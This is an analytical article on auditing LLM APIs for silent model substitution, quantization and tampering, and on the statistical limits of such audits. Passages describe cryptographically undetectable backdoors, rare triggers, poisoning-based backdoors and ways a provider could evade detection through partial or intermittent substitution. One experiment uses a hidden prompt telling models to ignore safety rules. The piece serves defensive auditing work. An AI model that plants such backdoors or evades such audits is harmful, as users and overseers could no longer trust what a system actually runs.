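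The confirmed case shows that B3IT works on a live service, but replacing a whole model is among the easiest changes to detect. Nobody has confirmed the cause of the other seven cases, and some might not involve the weights. Batching affects which of two nearly tied tokens comes first, so a lasting shift in traffic or hardware could have the same effect. The researchers also couldn't measure how many changes B3IT missed, because they had no complete record of what the providers did.

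Hourly checks would have cost an average of $0.52 per endpoint per year. This is less than the $2.20 in the controlled test only because these endpoints are cheaper than GPT-4.1.

### Monitoring with the same prompts throughout

After a change, the old border inputs may no longer have a tie, so a B3IT user may have to search for new ones. Stability Monitor, described in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026), avoids this search by using the same ordinary prompts on every endpoint. It collects 800 short replies each time, compared with 15 for B3IT, and converts each reply into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text as a point in space.

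For each prompt, it then measures how far apart the old and new replies lie, using the energy distance:

2 × E‖X − Y‖ − E‖X − X′‖ − E‖Y − Y′‖

Here E means the average, X and X′ are two old replies, and Y and Y′ are two new ones. The formula doubles the average distance between old and new replies, then subtracts the average distance within each group. Suppose the only replies are "yes" and "no", one unit apart, and the share of "yes" falls from 80% to 50%. An old and a new reply then differ by 0.5 on average, two old ones by 0.32, and two new ones by 0.5. The energy distance is 2 × 0.5 − 0.32 − 0.5 = 0.18, and it would be zero if the share had stayed the same.

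A permutation test turns the sum of these distances into a p-value. Stability Monitor combines the evidence from successive checks with a method that limits the total risk of a false alarm, however long the user keeps monitoring. All the comparisons use the same baseline, though, so an unusual baseline would affect them all.

Leshin and colleagues tested the system with hourly checks on models they ran themselves. It detected a different model family, a newer version, different server software and 8-bit quantization at the first check after each change. It needed 18 checks to detect a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6. The researchers don't report testing a change as small as a single step of fine-tuning, so these results don't show whether ordinary prompts can detect subtle changes as well as border inputs can.

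The system flagged a change at Parasail, a commercial service, in December 2025, and the company confirmed that it had switched hardware suppliers after a machine failed. DeepInfra's endpoint for Moonshot's Kimi-K2 model triggered an alarm at nearly every check in November 2025, while Moonshot's own endpoint triggered none. A user of an endpoint that unstable has no steady baseline and could hardly tell a new model from the usual variation.

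## How can a user check that an API serves the model it names?

If a model's weights are public, a user can check an API against a trusted copy by sending both the same prompts and testing whether the two sets of replies come from the same distribution.

With a few hundred requests, such tests usually detect a service that answers every request with a different model. They often miss 8-bit versions of the right model and services that use a substitute for only some requests. Honest providers can also fail the tests, because they choose their own temperature, system prompt and other settings.

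### Measuring the distance between two sets of replies

Model equality testing, the method of Gao and colleagues, starts with a kernel, a function that measures how similar two replies are. Their kernel counts the positions at which two replies to the same prompt have the same token:

k(y, y′) = number of positions i where y_i = y′_i

If each word is one token, "The cat sat down" and "The cat lay down" match at three positions. The method pads shorter replies with a filler token so that all replies have the same length.

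It then calculates a distance called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD = E[k(C, C′)] + E[k(S, S′)] − 2 × E[k(C, S)]

Here C and C′ are two replies from the trusted copy, S and S′ are two from the service, and E is the average over pairs of replies to the same prompt. The distance is zero if every reply is as likely to come from the service as from the copy. It is positive if replies from the same source tend to match at more positions than replies from different sources.

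In the earlier Stability Monitor example, the copy answers "yes" 80% of the time and the service 50%. Two replies from the copy match with probability 0.68, while two from the service, or one from each, match with probability 0.5. The distance is 0.68 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.18. This equals the energy distance, because the two formulas agree if the distance between replies is the number of positions at which they differ.

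Counting matching positions gets some information from every pair of replies, and it had the highest power of the five test statistics that Gao and colleagues compared. A simpler kernel that counted only identical replies would be zero for almost every pair in a small sample, because two 50-token replies are rarely identical.

It also misses some differences between models, because it only compares how often each token appears at each position. Suppose one model outputs "good dog" or "bad cat" with equal probability, and another outputs "good cat" or "bad dog" with equal probability. Both output "good" half the time and "dog" half the time, so the distance is zero, although they never give the same reply. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the distance can't separate all distributions, but found that it worked well for common alterations such as quantization and fine-tuning.

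The user can run a permutation test, as with log-probabilities, to decide whether a distance is too large to be chance. A user with a trusted copy can instead draw both groups from the copy to see how large the distance gets by chance alone. This takes more local computation but can give the test more power.

### Eleven of 31 Llama services differed

In simulations with ten replies to each of 25 prompts, the test always detected when one model replaced another, unless both belonged to the Llama family. For example, it distinguished Llama-3.1 8B from Llama-3.1 70B only 75% of the time. It also detected fine-tuning on computer code more than half the time, even though the prompts were extracts from Wikipedia. Fine-tuning a model for one task can therefore change its replies on others enough for a test to detect.

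In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints that served four Llama models across nine providers. Because 16-bit and 32-bit weights are both common, they compared each endpoint with both versions of its model and flagged it only if it differed from both. They repeated each comparison on ten samples, with a false-alarm rate of 1% each time, and required a difference in at least half of the samples.

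The test flagged 11 of the 31 endpoints. Four belonged to Perplexity, three to Amazon Bedrock, two to Groq, and one each to Fireworks and Replicate. All the endpoints from Anyscale, Azure, Deepinfra and Together AI passed. One of the researchers, Percy Liang, is a co-founder of Together AI. According to the paper, the researchers shared nothing with any provider before publication. Each audit with one set of prompts cost less than a dollar.

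These 11 endpoints gave different text from the copy of Meta's weights that the researchers ran, but that doesn't show that any provider served another model. Perplexity's replies varied less than the copy's, which a lower temperature could also cause. A pass also doesn't show that the provider left the model unchanged. Together AI's endpoints passed, although the company disclosed that it used quantization.

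### Ranking each reply against the copy's replies

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that needs only one reply per prompt from the service. The test compares that reply with 100 replies from the trusted copy to the same prompt.

The test reduces each reply to a score. For every token in the reply, the trusted copy sorts its vocabulary from most to least probable, and the token's rank is its place in that order. The score is the average logarithm of the ranks. A three-token reply with ranks 1, 1 and 5 scores (0 + 0 + 1.61) / 3 = 0.54, and one with ranks 1, 2 and 20 scores 1.23. A higher score means the reply is less likely under the trusted copy. Zhu and colleagues compared five scores and chose this one because it best separated original models from altered ones.

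The next step is to see where the service's score falls among the 100 scores from the copy:

r = (number of lower scores + U × number of equal scores) / 100

U is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. If 80 of the copy's replies have a lower score and four have the same score, r falls between 0.80 and 0.84.

If the service runs the same model with the same settings, its reply is just one more draw from the same distribution, so r is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. A substitute will often choose tokens that the copy finds unlikely, which produces too many values near 1. The Cramér–von Mises test measures how unevenly the values are spread. It sorts the n values from lowest to highest and calculates

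ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ ((2i − 1)/(2n) − r_i)²

where r_i is now the i-th lowest. With four prompts, perfectly even values would be 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875, which give the minimum, 0.02. Values of 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95 give 0.61, which would happen by chance less than 5% of the time.

A user who sends each prompt only once can take the prompts from ordinary conversations, and the experiments used real questions that people had asked ChatGPT. A provider would find these harder to recognize as a test than ten copies of the same unusual prompt. A test with 100 prompts takes 100 requests to the service, but the user must also generate 10,000 replies locally from the trusted copy.

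### Four-bit and eight-bit versions

Zhu and colleagues compared their test with model equality testing at 100 requests each. They varied the share of replies that came from the substitute from 0% to 100% and averaged the power over that range. Both tests have a false-alarm rate of 5%, so a test that could not detect the substitute would score about 0.05.

| Substitute | Rank test | Model equality testing |
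|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, 4 bits | 0.392 | 0.214 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, 4 bits | 0.642 | 0.625 |
| Mistral-7B, 4 bits | 0.586 | 0.500 |
| Gemma-2-9B, 8 bits | 0.049 | 0.043 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, 8 bits | 0.132 | 0.158 |
| Mistral-7B, 8 bits | 0.049 | 0.090 |

The rank test did better than model equality testing on the 4-bit versions, but neither test could reliably detect the 8-bit versions. Both worked much better when the researchers added a hidden system prompt telling the model to ignore its safety rules. The rank test then scored between 0.86 and 0.90, and model equality testing between 0.75 and 0.82.

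Zhu and colleagues also tested commercial services. Both methods flagged Llama-3.2-3B on Nebius and Novita in more than 94% of tests. On Hugging Face's service, model equality testing flagged Mistral-7B every time, but the rank test flagged it 19% of the time. The service left out the space at the start of each reply. This shifted every later character by one position, so otherwise identical replies no longer matched. After the researchers restored the space, model equality testing flagged the service only 21% of the time.

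A change of chip can also cause false alarms. The researchers recorded the reference on an Nvidia A6000 and tested the same models on an Nvidia A100. Model equality testing flagged the unchanged Llama and Mistral models about 14% of the time instead of the intended 5%. The rank test flagged Llama 9% of the time and Mistral 6%.

### Crafted prompts and shared random numbers

A user who has the weights can also use them to design the prompts, much as owners of classifiers design markers. For language models, ESF and RESF, two methods from 2025 that *DistDNA* (2026) cites, look for prompts that make the model's output especially sensitive to tampering. RESF uses entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over the possible tokens.

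A user can also increase sensitivity by removing the randomness. A computer picks a random token using a number that looks random but is determined by a starting value called the seed. If the user knows the provider's seed and sampling method, they can repeat the draw on the trusted copy and compare the tokens directly.

Suppose the service draws a number between 0 and 1 and returns "yes" if the number is below the probability of "yes". The small change in the earlier example lowered that probability from 73.3% to 71.9%. With a shared seed, the copy and the service give different answers only when the number falls between 0.719 and 0.733, about once in 70 draws. Without a shared seed, detecting the same change took roughly 20,000 replies from each model.

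*DiFR* (2025) describes Token-DiFR, a method that compares tokens under a shared seed. It allows for small differences in arithmetic between machines and reliably detects wrongly configured models from batches of 5,000 to 10,000 tokens. The result applies to the whole batch, so the user can't tell whether a particular reply came from the right model. The method works with standard software, but it is unsuitable for checking a provider that won't cooperate, because the provider has to reveal the seed and how it samples.

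### Quantized models write almost the same text

Cai and colleagues tried to train classifiers to recognize quantized models by their writing. They collected 10,000 training texts from each version of four models, including Llama-3-70B, and trained four kinds of classifier to distinguish the original from its 8-bit versions. The classifiers were between 48.7% and 51.7% accurate, and guessing would give 50%. Earlier work with the same kind of classifier had reached about 98% accuracy in telling unrelated models apart, and 80% for larger and smaller models from the same series.

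This shows that 8-bit quantization leaves no obvious trace in a model's style, though a better classifier or far more text might reveal a difference between the texts.

Asking the model what it is works even less well. The models usually named their family and developer, but answered questions about their size or quantization correctly less than 5% of the time. A provider can also change the reply with a system prompt. When Cai and colleagues told Gemma, Mistral and Qwen models that they were Llama, the models' answers about their identity became much less accurate.

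Quantizing a model to 8 bits barely changes its benchmark scores. The 8-bit version of Llama-3-70B scored 77.8% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 78.2% for the original. An auditor would need thousands of questions to distinguish a difference this small from chance.

### How partial substitution dilutes the evidence

A provider can make detection harder by using the substitute for only some requests. Cai and colleagues describe the result as a mixture:

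P_mixed(y | x) = p × P_true(y | x) + (1 − p) × P_sub(y | x)

Here P(y | x) is the probability of reply y to prompt x, p is the share of requests that go to the true model, and the rest go to the substitute. In the example above, the true model outputs "yes" 80% of the time and the substitute 50%. If the substitute answers 10% of requests, the service returns "yes" 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 50% = 77% of the time.

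The gap in the probability of "yes" shrinks from 30 percentage points to 3, but the MMD shrinks from 0.18 to 0.0018, because it depends on the square of the gap:

MMD_mixed = (1 − p)² × MMD_full

Sampling noise in the estimated distance is roughly inversely proportional to the number of replies. For the same power, detecting 10% substitution therefore takes about 100 times as many replies as detecting full substitution, and detecting 20% takes about 25 times as many.

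Cai and colleagues mixed replies from a large Llama model with replies from its 8-bit version. When the 8-bit version wrote 20% of the replies, the power of model equality testing fell to about 5%, equal to the false-alarm rate. For a smaller model, the power was below 20% even when the 8-bit version wrote every reply. Gao and colleagues' median power of 77.4% was much higher, but it also covered 4-bit weights and watermarks. Zhu and colleagues' results also suggest that 8-bit versions are among the hardest to detect.

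A provider that diverts 10% of requests to another model saves at most about 10% of its computing costs, so the substitutions that are hardest to detect are also the least profitable. This limits the financial damage but doesn't protect a user who needs every reply to come from the right model.

### Why honest providers raise false alarms

All these tests assume that the service and the trusted copy use the same settings. Providers don't always document theirs, and they may ignore the ones that a user requests. Besides the temperature, a provider may change:

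- the cutoffs that exclude unlikely tokens from the draw (top-p and top-k)
- the penalties that lower the scores of tokens the reply has already used
- the system prompt, if the provider adds one of its own
- the precision of the weights and the software that runs the model.

These settings can affect the replies more than a partial substitution does. If the true model says "yes" 80% of the time at temperature 1, it says "yes" 88% of the time at temperature 0.7. An honest provider at the lower temperature therefore differs from the reference by 8 percentage points, while a dishonest one that substitutes 10% of replies differs by only 3. A threshold low enough to catch the dishonest provider would also flag the honest one.

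Setting the temperature to zero to remove randomness doesn't solve this. Cai and colleagues sent 100 questions to several services that ran Llama-3-8B or Gemma-2-9B at temperature zero, and no reply exactly matched the one from the researchers' own copy of the model.

The user can instead treat many configurations as honest and flag a service only if it differs from all of them. Gao and colleagues did this for two levels of precision. But each additional configuration can raise the threshold for flagging, and a test that passes every honest configuration may no longer detect a partial substitution.

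### Counting replies that remain unusual

*API-TAIL*, an October 2026 preprint from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a method meant to avoid this loss of power. A different temperature or system prompt tends to shift all the replies together, whereas a partial substitution adds a few replies that the true model would be unlikely to produce. The method first adjusts for the shared shift, then counts the replies that still look unusual.

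The score is based on surprisal, which is minus the log-probability of a token, so unlikely tokens have a high surprisal. For each position t in a reply, the trusted copy supplies the surprisal s_t of the token that the service returned, the average surprisal H_t that the copy's own choices would have there, and the variance σ_t² of that surprisal. The score of the reply is

z = Σ (s_t − H_t) / √(Σ σ_t²)

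In the earlier example, "yes" has a probability of 73% and a surprisal of 0.31, and "no" has a probability of 27% and a surprisal of 1.31. The average surprisal is 0.58 and the variance is 0.20. In a reply of 30 such tokens, the copy would produce "no" about eight times. A reply with eight "no" tokens scores close to zero, and one with 20 scores 4.9. If each token comes from the copy's probabilities, scores approximately follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, so few exceed 3.

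All these quantities depend on the temperature, which the user may not know. *API-TAIL* therefore tries every temperature from 0.30 to 1.80 in steps of 0.01 and keeps the one that brings the sum of the batch's scores closest to zero. If the provider uses 0.7 instead of 1, the method should choose a value near 0.7, and the difference no longer makes the replies look unusual. The fitted temperature can also offset part of the shift caused by penalties or a system prompt.

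The test then counts the replies with a score above 3. To set the threshold for this count, the user runs the trusted copy in 16 to 19 honest configurations, with different temperatures, cutoffs, penalties, precisions and system prompts. For each configuration, they simulate many audits and find the count that only 5% of them exceed. The highest of these counts becomes the threshold.

For 200 replies, the threshold was between five and eight unusual replies, depending on the model and the type of request. With a threshold of seven, eight unusual replies trigger an alarm. A substitute that answers 10% of requests produces about 20 of the 200 replies, so about 40% of its replies must be unusual to trigger the alarm, or fewer if some of the named model's replies are unusual too.

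### False alarms and power on current models

The preprint tested the method on two models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B-it, using short and long requests. Short requests allowed up to 30 tokens at a fixed temperature, while long requests allowed up to 400 tokens at the provider's default settings. On 26 endpoints that the researchers classed as honest, the false-alarm rate was at most 6.9%.

They then simulated partial substitution by mixing real replies from other models with replies from the trusted copy. The table shows the power with 200 requests when 10% of the replies came from the substitute.

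| Named model | Substitute | Short replies | Long replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, outside provider | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, developer's platform | 42% | 0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 73% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.8-Flash | 83% | 99% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 89% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |
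| Gemma-4-31B-it | Qwen3.8-27B | 99% | 100% |

The power was at least 69% in 13 of the 16 settings. The other three all involved Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release of the named model. In two of those three, increasing the number of requests to 400 raised the power for short replies from 33% to 62% and from 42% to 71%.

In the third setting, sending more requests made no difference. Even with 400 requests, the test's power was zero when 10% of replies were substituted and at most 7% when 25% were. The test could detect the same substitute when an outside provider served it, so the cause is probably how the developer's platform runs the model by default. A provider that copied those settings could replace a quarter of its replies with the older model and almost always pass the test.

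When the temperature was not fitted, the test's power to detect the main substitute fell to zero for three of the four combinations of model and request type. When the honest configurations did not include penalties, the test flagged the Qwen developer's own endpoint 27% of the time on short requests.

An audit cost at most 16 cents in API charges and took two to eight minutes on a graphics processor, so it is practical for anyone whose hardware can run the named model.

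### What the comparison with older tests shows

In the preprint's main comparison, which used short replies, model equality testing and the rank test had no power against 10% substitution. But the researchers had adapted both tests by calibrating them on the same honest configurations, which raised their thresholds. They also gave model equality testing two replies per prompt instead of ten. In a separate experiment on Qwen3.8-27B with ten replies per prompt, power was also zero, even at 25% substitution.

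The failures show that the adapted tests couldn't both tolerate many honest settings and detect a partial substitution. The original versions may still be useful, since a user who knows the provider's settings can calibrate either test on those settings alone and get more statistical power. The company designed the new method, the adaptations and the experiments, so an independent comparison would be valuable.

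The false-alarm rates are also uncertain because the researchers had no direct evidence of which model each endpoint ran. They classed endpoints as honest based on public documentation and a brief check that they followed the requested temperature. If one of the 26 was secretly using a substitute, its low alarm rate means the test failed to detect the substitution.

The user partly decides what counts as honest. The configurations treated as honest included 4-bit weights, so the test isn't designed to flag a provider for using them, and it rarely flagged 4-bit endpoints on short requests. A user paying for full precision would need to remove those configurations and recalibrate the test. Providers' system prompts caused more alarms. The test flagged one Qwen endpoint in 79% of audits with short requests and 99% with long ones, even though the provider disclosed that it added a system prompt.

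### Unofficial resellers

Users can't run a trusted copy of a model such as GPT-5, because its weights are secret. If they buy access through a reseller, they can only compare the reseller's API with the official one. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Real Money, Fake Models* for what they call shadow APIs. These resellers don't document where their access comes from, and they often sell it in countries that the official provider doesn't serve.

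The researchers found 17 of these services in the code of 187 research papers, 116 of which had passed peer review. Individuals who gave no clear identity ran 15 of the 17. Between September and December 2025, the researchers examined three closely, testing eight models on each, or 24 endpoints in all.

The largest differences were in accuracy. The official Gemini-2.5-flash answered 83.8% of medical exam questions correctly, while the three resellers' versions averaged 37%. Zhang and colleagues also used LLMmap, a fingerprinting tool that sends a fixed set of questions and finds the known model whose answers are most similar. On 11 of the 24 endpoints, the closest match was not the model the reseller named. For example, two resellers' GPT-5 most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model.

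The researchers set up six endpoints with known models to measure how often these methods make mistakes. LLMmap flagged honest endpoints 3% of the time and missed substitutes 5% of the time. At that false-alarm rate, fewer than one of the 24 endpoints would fail by chance on average, so false alarms can't explain 11 failures. Model equality testing also found differences in 40 of 66 comparisons between a reseller and the official API, where chance would produce about three.

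This is strong evidence that many of the endpoints behaved differently from the official ones during those months. The evidence about which models they ran is weaker. LLMmap picks the closest model in its database, so it returns a match even if the true model isn't there or the reseller has changed the settings. One reseller's GPT-4o-mini most resembled GPT-4o, and another's GPT-5-mini most resembled GPT-5. A reseller trying to save money is unlikely to substitute a more expensive model, so in these cases the tool may have failed to distinguish closely related models.

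The match with GLM-4-9B is also doubtful. The two GPT-5 endpoints scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official one on a difficult mathematics competition, and Zhang and colleagues would expect a much larger drop from such a small model.

Conversely, a correct match doesn't guarantee that the service works as it should. All three resellers' Gemini-2.5-flash passed the fingerprint test despite the collapse in medical accuracy. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the resellers may have served the right model but disabled or shortened its reasoning to save money. That would explain both results, but only the resellers can confirm it.

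The findings also don't show that the resellers meant to deceive anyone, since the resellers may not know what their own suppliers run. The findings don't extend to the other 14 services, which the researchers didn't test in this way. The researchers didn't repeat the experiments in the 187 papers, so they can't say how many of those papers' results are wrong. Authors who used one of these services can't be sure which model produced their data, and testing the service now wouldn't tell them, because the reseller may have switched models since.

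## Which changes can pass every affordable test?

A changed model can pass a test even if the provider treats every query like an ordinary request. The change may alter so few answers that the tester never sees one, respond only to a trigger that nobody can find without a secret key, or be inactive when the queries arrive. Random sampling can't rule out such changes, but it does let the tester put an upper bound on the share of answers that changed for the kind of input sampled.

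### What 300 unchanged answers prove

Suppose an owner sends n randomly drawn ordinary inputs to a deterministic classifier, and every label matches the trusted copy's. If the deployed model gave a different label on a share p of such inputs, all n labels would match with probability (1 − p)^n. To find the largest plausible p, the owner sets this probability to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

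For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

The owner can say with 95% confidence that the labels differ on at most about 3/n of such inputs, because if the true share were higher, the test would have found a changed label more than 95% of the time. For 99% confidence, the limit is 4.6/n.

| Queries with no changed label | Largest plausible share of changed labels | Changed labels per million requests at that share |
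|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 1 |

If a query costs a tenth of a cent, a limit of 1% costs 30 cents, 0.01% costs $30 and 0.0001% costs $3,000.

This bound holds for any kind of tampering, unlike a query budget based on a marker's flip rate. But the inputs have to be a random sample. If 300 markers keep their labels, the 1% limit applies only to markers of that kind, and some kinds flip less often than ordinary inputs.

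The bound doesn't carry over directly to language models, because even an unchanged model can give different replies to the same question. A tester can instead count replies that the unchanged model would practically never give, such as a reply containing Thai characters to an English question. If 300 random questions produce none, such replies make up at most about 1% of answers to questions of that kind.

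### Inputs missing from the sample

Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, gives the example of a self-driving car whose test pictures rarely show snow. A customer in a snowy region may drive in snow on nearly every trip.

Suppose one test picture in 1,000 shows snow, and an altered classifier mislabels all the snowy pictures and no others. A random sample of 300 pictures will miss the change 74% of the time. The 1% limit is correct for the test pictures, but the customer gets wrong labels on nearly every trip.

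Srivastava proves that analyzing the same sample more cleverly can't solve this problem. Let ε be the share of affected inputs in the test collection, δ their share in actual use, and L the difference in error rate between affected and unaffected inputs. In the worst case, any estimate of the error rate in use from m random test inputs is wrong by an average of at least

(δ × L / 4) × (1 − ε)^m

For a customer who drives only in snow, δ and L are both 1, so with 300 pictures the average error is at least 19 percentage points. The sample usually contains no snow, and then the unaltered and altered classifiers give the same answers.

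In this example, if the tester sampled snowy pictures separately, the first one would expose the change, but the tester has to think of snow beforehand. The same applies to languages, camera types and anything else that is rare in the test collection but common for some users.

### Changes too small for the markers

Le Merrer and Trédan looked for the smallest change they could detect in their fully connected digit classifier. They set all weights below a threshold to zero and raised the threshold in steps of 0.001.

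At a threshold of 0.003, the weights had changed but accuracy on the 10,000 test pictures was still 98.49%. Le Merrer and Trédan treat the two models as indistinguishable on those pictures. Equal accuracy doesn't prove that they are, because new errors can offset corrected ones. If all 10,000 labels matched, the sampling bound would limit the share of changed labels on similar pictures to 0.03%.

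At 0.004, accuracy fell by 0.02%, or about two pictures in 10,000. Some labels had therefore changed, but neither 100 random test pictures nor 100 markers sensitive to weight noise revealed the change. If exactly two test pictures changed label, the owner would need to send 9,000 of the 10,000 to have a 99% chance of including at least one of them. The face-recognition trojan that the researchers cite lowered accuracy by about 2%, a hundred times as much.

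Better markers lower this limit but don't remove it. For the weak changes that the researchers could detect, the flip rate ranged from 1% to 10% for markers sensitive to weight noise and from 0.01% to about 0.5% for test pictures. At the low end of each range, a 99% chance of detection requires 459 markers or about 46,000 test pictures. The five larger image models showed the same pattern. Neither kind of input detected the smallest change, and only the markers detected the next smallest.

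A change that alters two labels in 10,000 does little harm if the affected pictures are random, but it can do much more if someone chose them, for example to make a face-recognition lock open for one extra person.

### Triggers too rare to find by chance

As with markers, if a share ε of inputs contains a trigger, a tester who samples at random needs about 4.6/ε queries for a 99% chance of finding one. Suppose a language model misbehaves only when a prompt starts with one particular string of eight letters. There are about 209 billion such strings, so a tester would need about 960 billion random tries for the same chance of finding the right one.

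Choosing each query based on earlier answers may not help. Srivastava considers triggers that are scattered over the inputs as if at random and don't affect the answers to other inputs. Those answers therefore contain no clue to where the triggers are, so m queries find one with probability at most m × ε, where ε is the fraction of inputs that are triggers. If one input in a million is a trigger, 10,000 queries have at most a 1% chance of finding one.

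Ordinary trojans are easier to detect because the attacker retrains weights that the model also uses for other inputs, which moves the model's decision boundaries. That is why random black-and-white images exposed a trojan in the earlier experiment.

### A theorem about triggers without side effects

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that a trigger mechanism can work without detectable side effects, assuming that one-way functions exist. A one-way function is quick to compute, but no efficient algorithm can reverse it. Multiplying two large prime numbers is a likely example, because nobody knows a fast way to recover the primes from the product on an ordinary computer.

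Under that assumption, whoever supplies a classifier can plant a mechanism with these properties, whatever training procedure produced the model:

- Someone with the secret key can slightly modify any input to change the model's answer.
- Without the key, no efficient algorithm can find even one input on which the original and the altered model differ, except with negligible probability.
- Seeing some of the modified inputs doesn't help anyone without the key to make new ones.

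"Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the key. A tester with unlimited time could find a difference by trying every input. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, but digital signatures depend on them, so a proof that they don't exist would break much of today's computer security.

Goldwasser and colleagues describe a bank that hires a company to train its loan classifier. The company could sell applicants tiny changes to their applications that guarantee approval, and the classifier would still look normal in the bank's tests. This is consistent with the sampling bound, since ordinary applicants would get the same decisions with or without the tampering. The theorem shows that such tampering is possible, but it isn't evidence that anyone has done it.

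The theorem applies when an owner tests the deployed model by comparing its answers with those of a trusted copy, because it assumes the tester has access to both models. But an owner who can read the deployed file can compare its hash with the original's. The bank cannot do this because it never had a clean original.

A second theorem in the same paper covers testers who can read the weights. For certain simple networks with one hidden layer, no efficient test can distinguish the altered network from an honestly trained one, assuming that some well-studied problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard. An owner who kept the original file could still see that the weights are different.

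### What later work has answered

Later papers have looked for protection that doesn't depend on detecting the mechanism by queries. The 2022 paper itself suggests running the model on several copies of each input, each with different random noise added, and averaging the answers. This works if the noise is much larger than the modification that activates the mechanism. But an attacker who knows the noise level can design a mechanism that uses larger modifications. More noise also makes the model less accurate.

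Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) show in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that a user can sometimes remove the effect of a trigger without finding it. Their method comes from a technique for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers but gets a random 15% of calculations wrong. To find 27 + 45, the user picks a random number, say 31, asks for 27 + 31 and 45 − 31, and then asks for the sum of the two results, 58 + 14.

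All three calculations are correct about 61% of the time. If the user repeats this 101 times with different random numbers, the most common result has about a 99% chance of being correct, even if the program always gets 27 + 45 wrong.

The user sends the model random inputs related to the suspicious one and uses its answers to calculate the answer for the suspicious input, which never reaches the model. This needs only queries, but it works only if the correct answers follow a suitable mathematical pattern, such as being close to a linear function of the input, as with the spam filter's score. Tasks such as recognizing faces have no known pattern of this kind, and the researchers call their results preliminary. The method also doesn't tell the user whether anyone has changed the model.

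*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) examines whether a defender can recognize a trigger when someone uses it. In the paper's game, the attacker alters a model so that its answer changes on a randomly drawn trigger but on no more than a fraction ε of inputs overall. The defender then receives either the original model with a random input or the altered model with the trigger, and must say which.

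With unlimited computing time, the defender wins almost every time if ε is far below 1/d. Here d is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the class of models can label in every possible combination. With realistic computing time, defense is possible for any class that an efficient algorithm can learn from examples. If the model can be any reasonably small program, defense is impossible under certain cryptographic assumptions. The defender needs the model's weights, so an outside tester can't use this defense.

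An attacker can plant triggers by poisoning the training data. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that the rule for what counts as a trigger can't be protected cryptographically if it enters training only through the labels of poisoned examples. The training procedure must have learned the rule from those examples, so a defender with as many labeled examples can repeat the training and learn it too.

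In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, the attacker couldn't plant a rule that was too hard for the defender to learn, which is consistent with the proof. This limits what poisoning can achieve, but in the 2022 theorem the attacker can alter the model directly. The defender in Kaneko's proof also needs the weights and examples of triggered inputs, and the proof is about reconstructing a trigger rule rather than detecting that one exists.

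None of these results gives a tester who has only queries a way to detect the mechanism in the 2022 theorem.

### Changes that come and go

A test can detect a change only if the change is active when the queries arrive. If a change lasts six hours and starts at a random time, a daily test misses it 75% of the time, but an hourly test always runs during it. A change that is active for the same hour every day could escape a daily noon test forever. If the tester picks a random time each day, 109 tests give a 99% chance that at least one falls within that hour.

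The rule for raising an alarm can also miss a brief change. In their log-probability study, Chauvin and colleagues averaged 24 hourly responses and ignored differences below 1.0. A change that affects only one response shifts the average by 1/24 of its size, so it would have to move the log-probabilities by about 24 to reach that threshold. B3IT's four-day rule also excludes brief changes, so neither study shows how often such changes occur.

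### Changes that reach only some users

If a provider changes the model only for customers in one country, a tester elsewhere will never see the change, however many queries they send. The sampling bound must then be based on the number of accounts tested instead of the number of queries. If testers find no change on 300 randomly chosen accounts, at most about 1% of accounts are affected, assuming the testers send enough queries from each account to detect a change.

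Accidental faults can also affect users unevenly. The routing error at Anthropic in August 2025 initially affected about 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. If the service had routed every request independently, 300 queries would have had a 91% chance of reaching a wrong server at least once. But Anthropic described its routing as "sticky", so later requests tended to go to the same server as an earlier one. A tester who sent all 300 queries in one conversation might therefore have had little more than a 0.8% chance of reaching a wrong server.

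The share of affected requests also depended on where the customer bought access. It peaked at 16% overall but at only 0.18% on Amazon Bedrock, and it stayed below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI. If each request had been routed independently, a tester would have needed 27 queries at the overall peak to have a 99% chance of reaching a wrong server, about 2,600 on Bedrock and more than a million on Vertex AI. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message go to a wrong server. Some users had problems while others saw normal performance, which the company says led to "confusing and contradictory reports".

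### Faults that appear only in long conversations

Most of the tests described so far send a single prompt and read the reply, so they can't detect a fault that depends on earlier turns in the conversation. On March 26, 2026, Anthropic made a change to Claude Code that was supposed to clear the model's old reasoning once when a user returned after more than an hour. Anthropic says a bug instead cleared it on every later turn, leaving only the most recent block of reasoning. The model kept working but, according to InfoQ (2026), with less and less memory of why it had chosen its approach. Anthropic fixed the bug on April 10.

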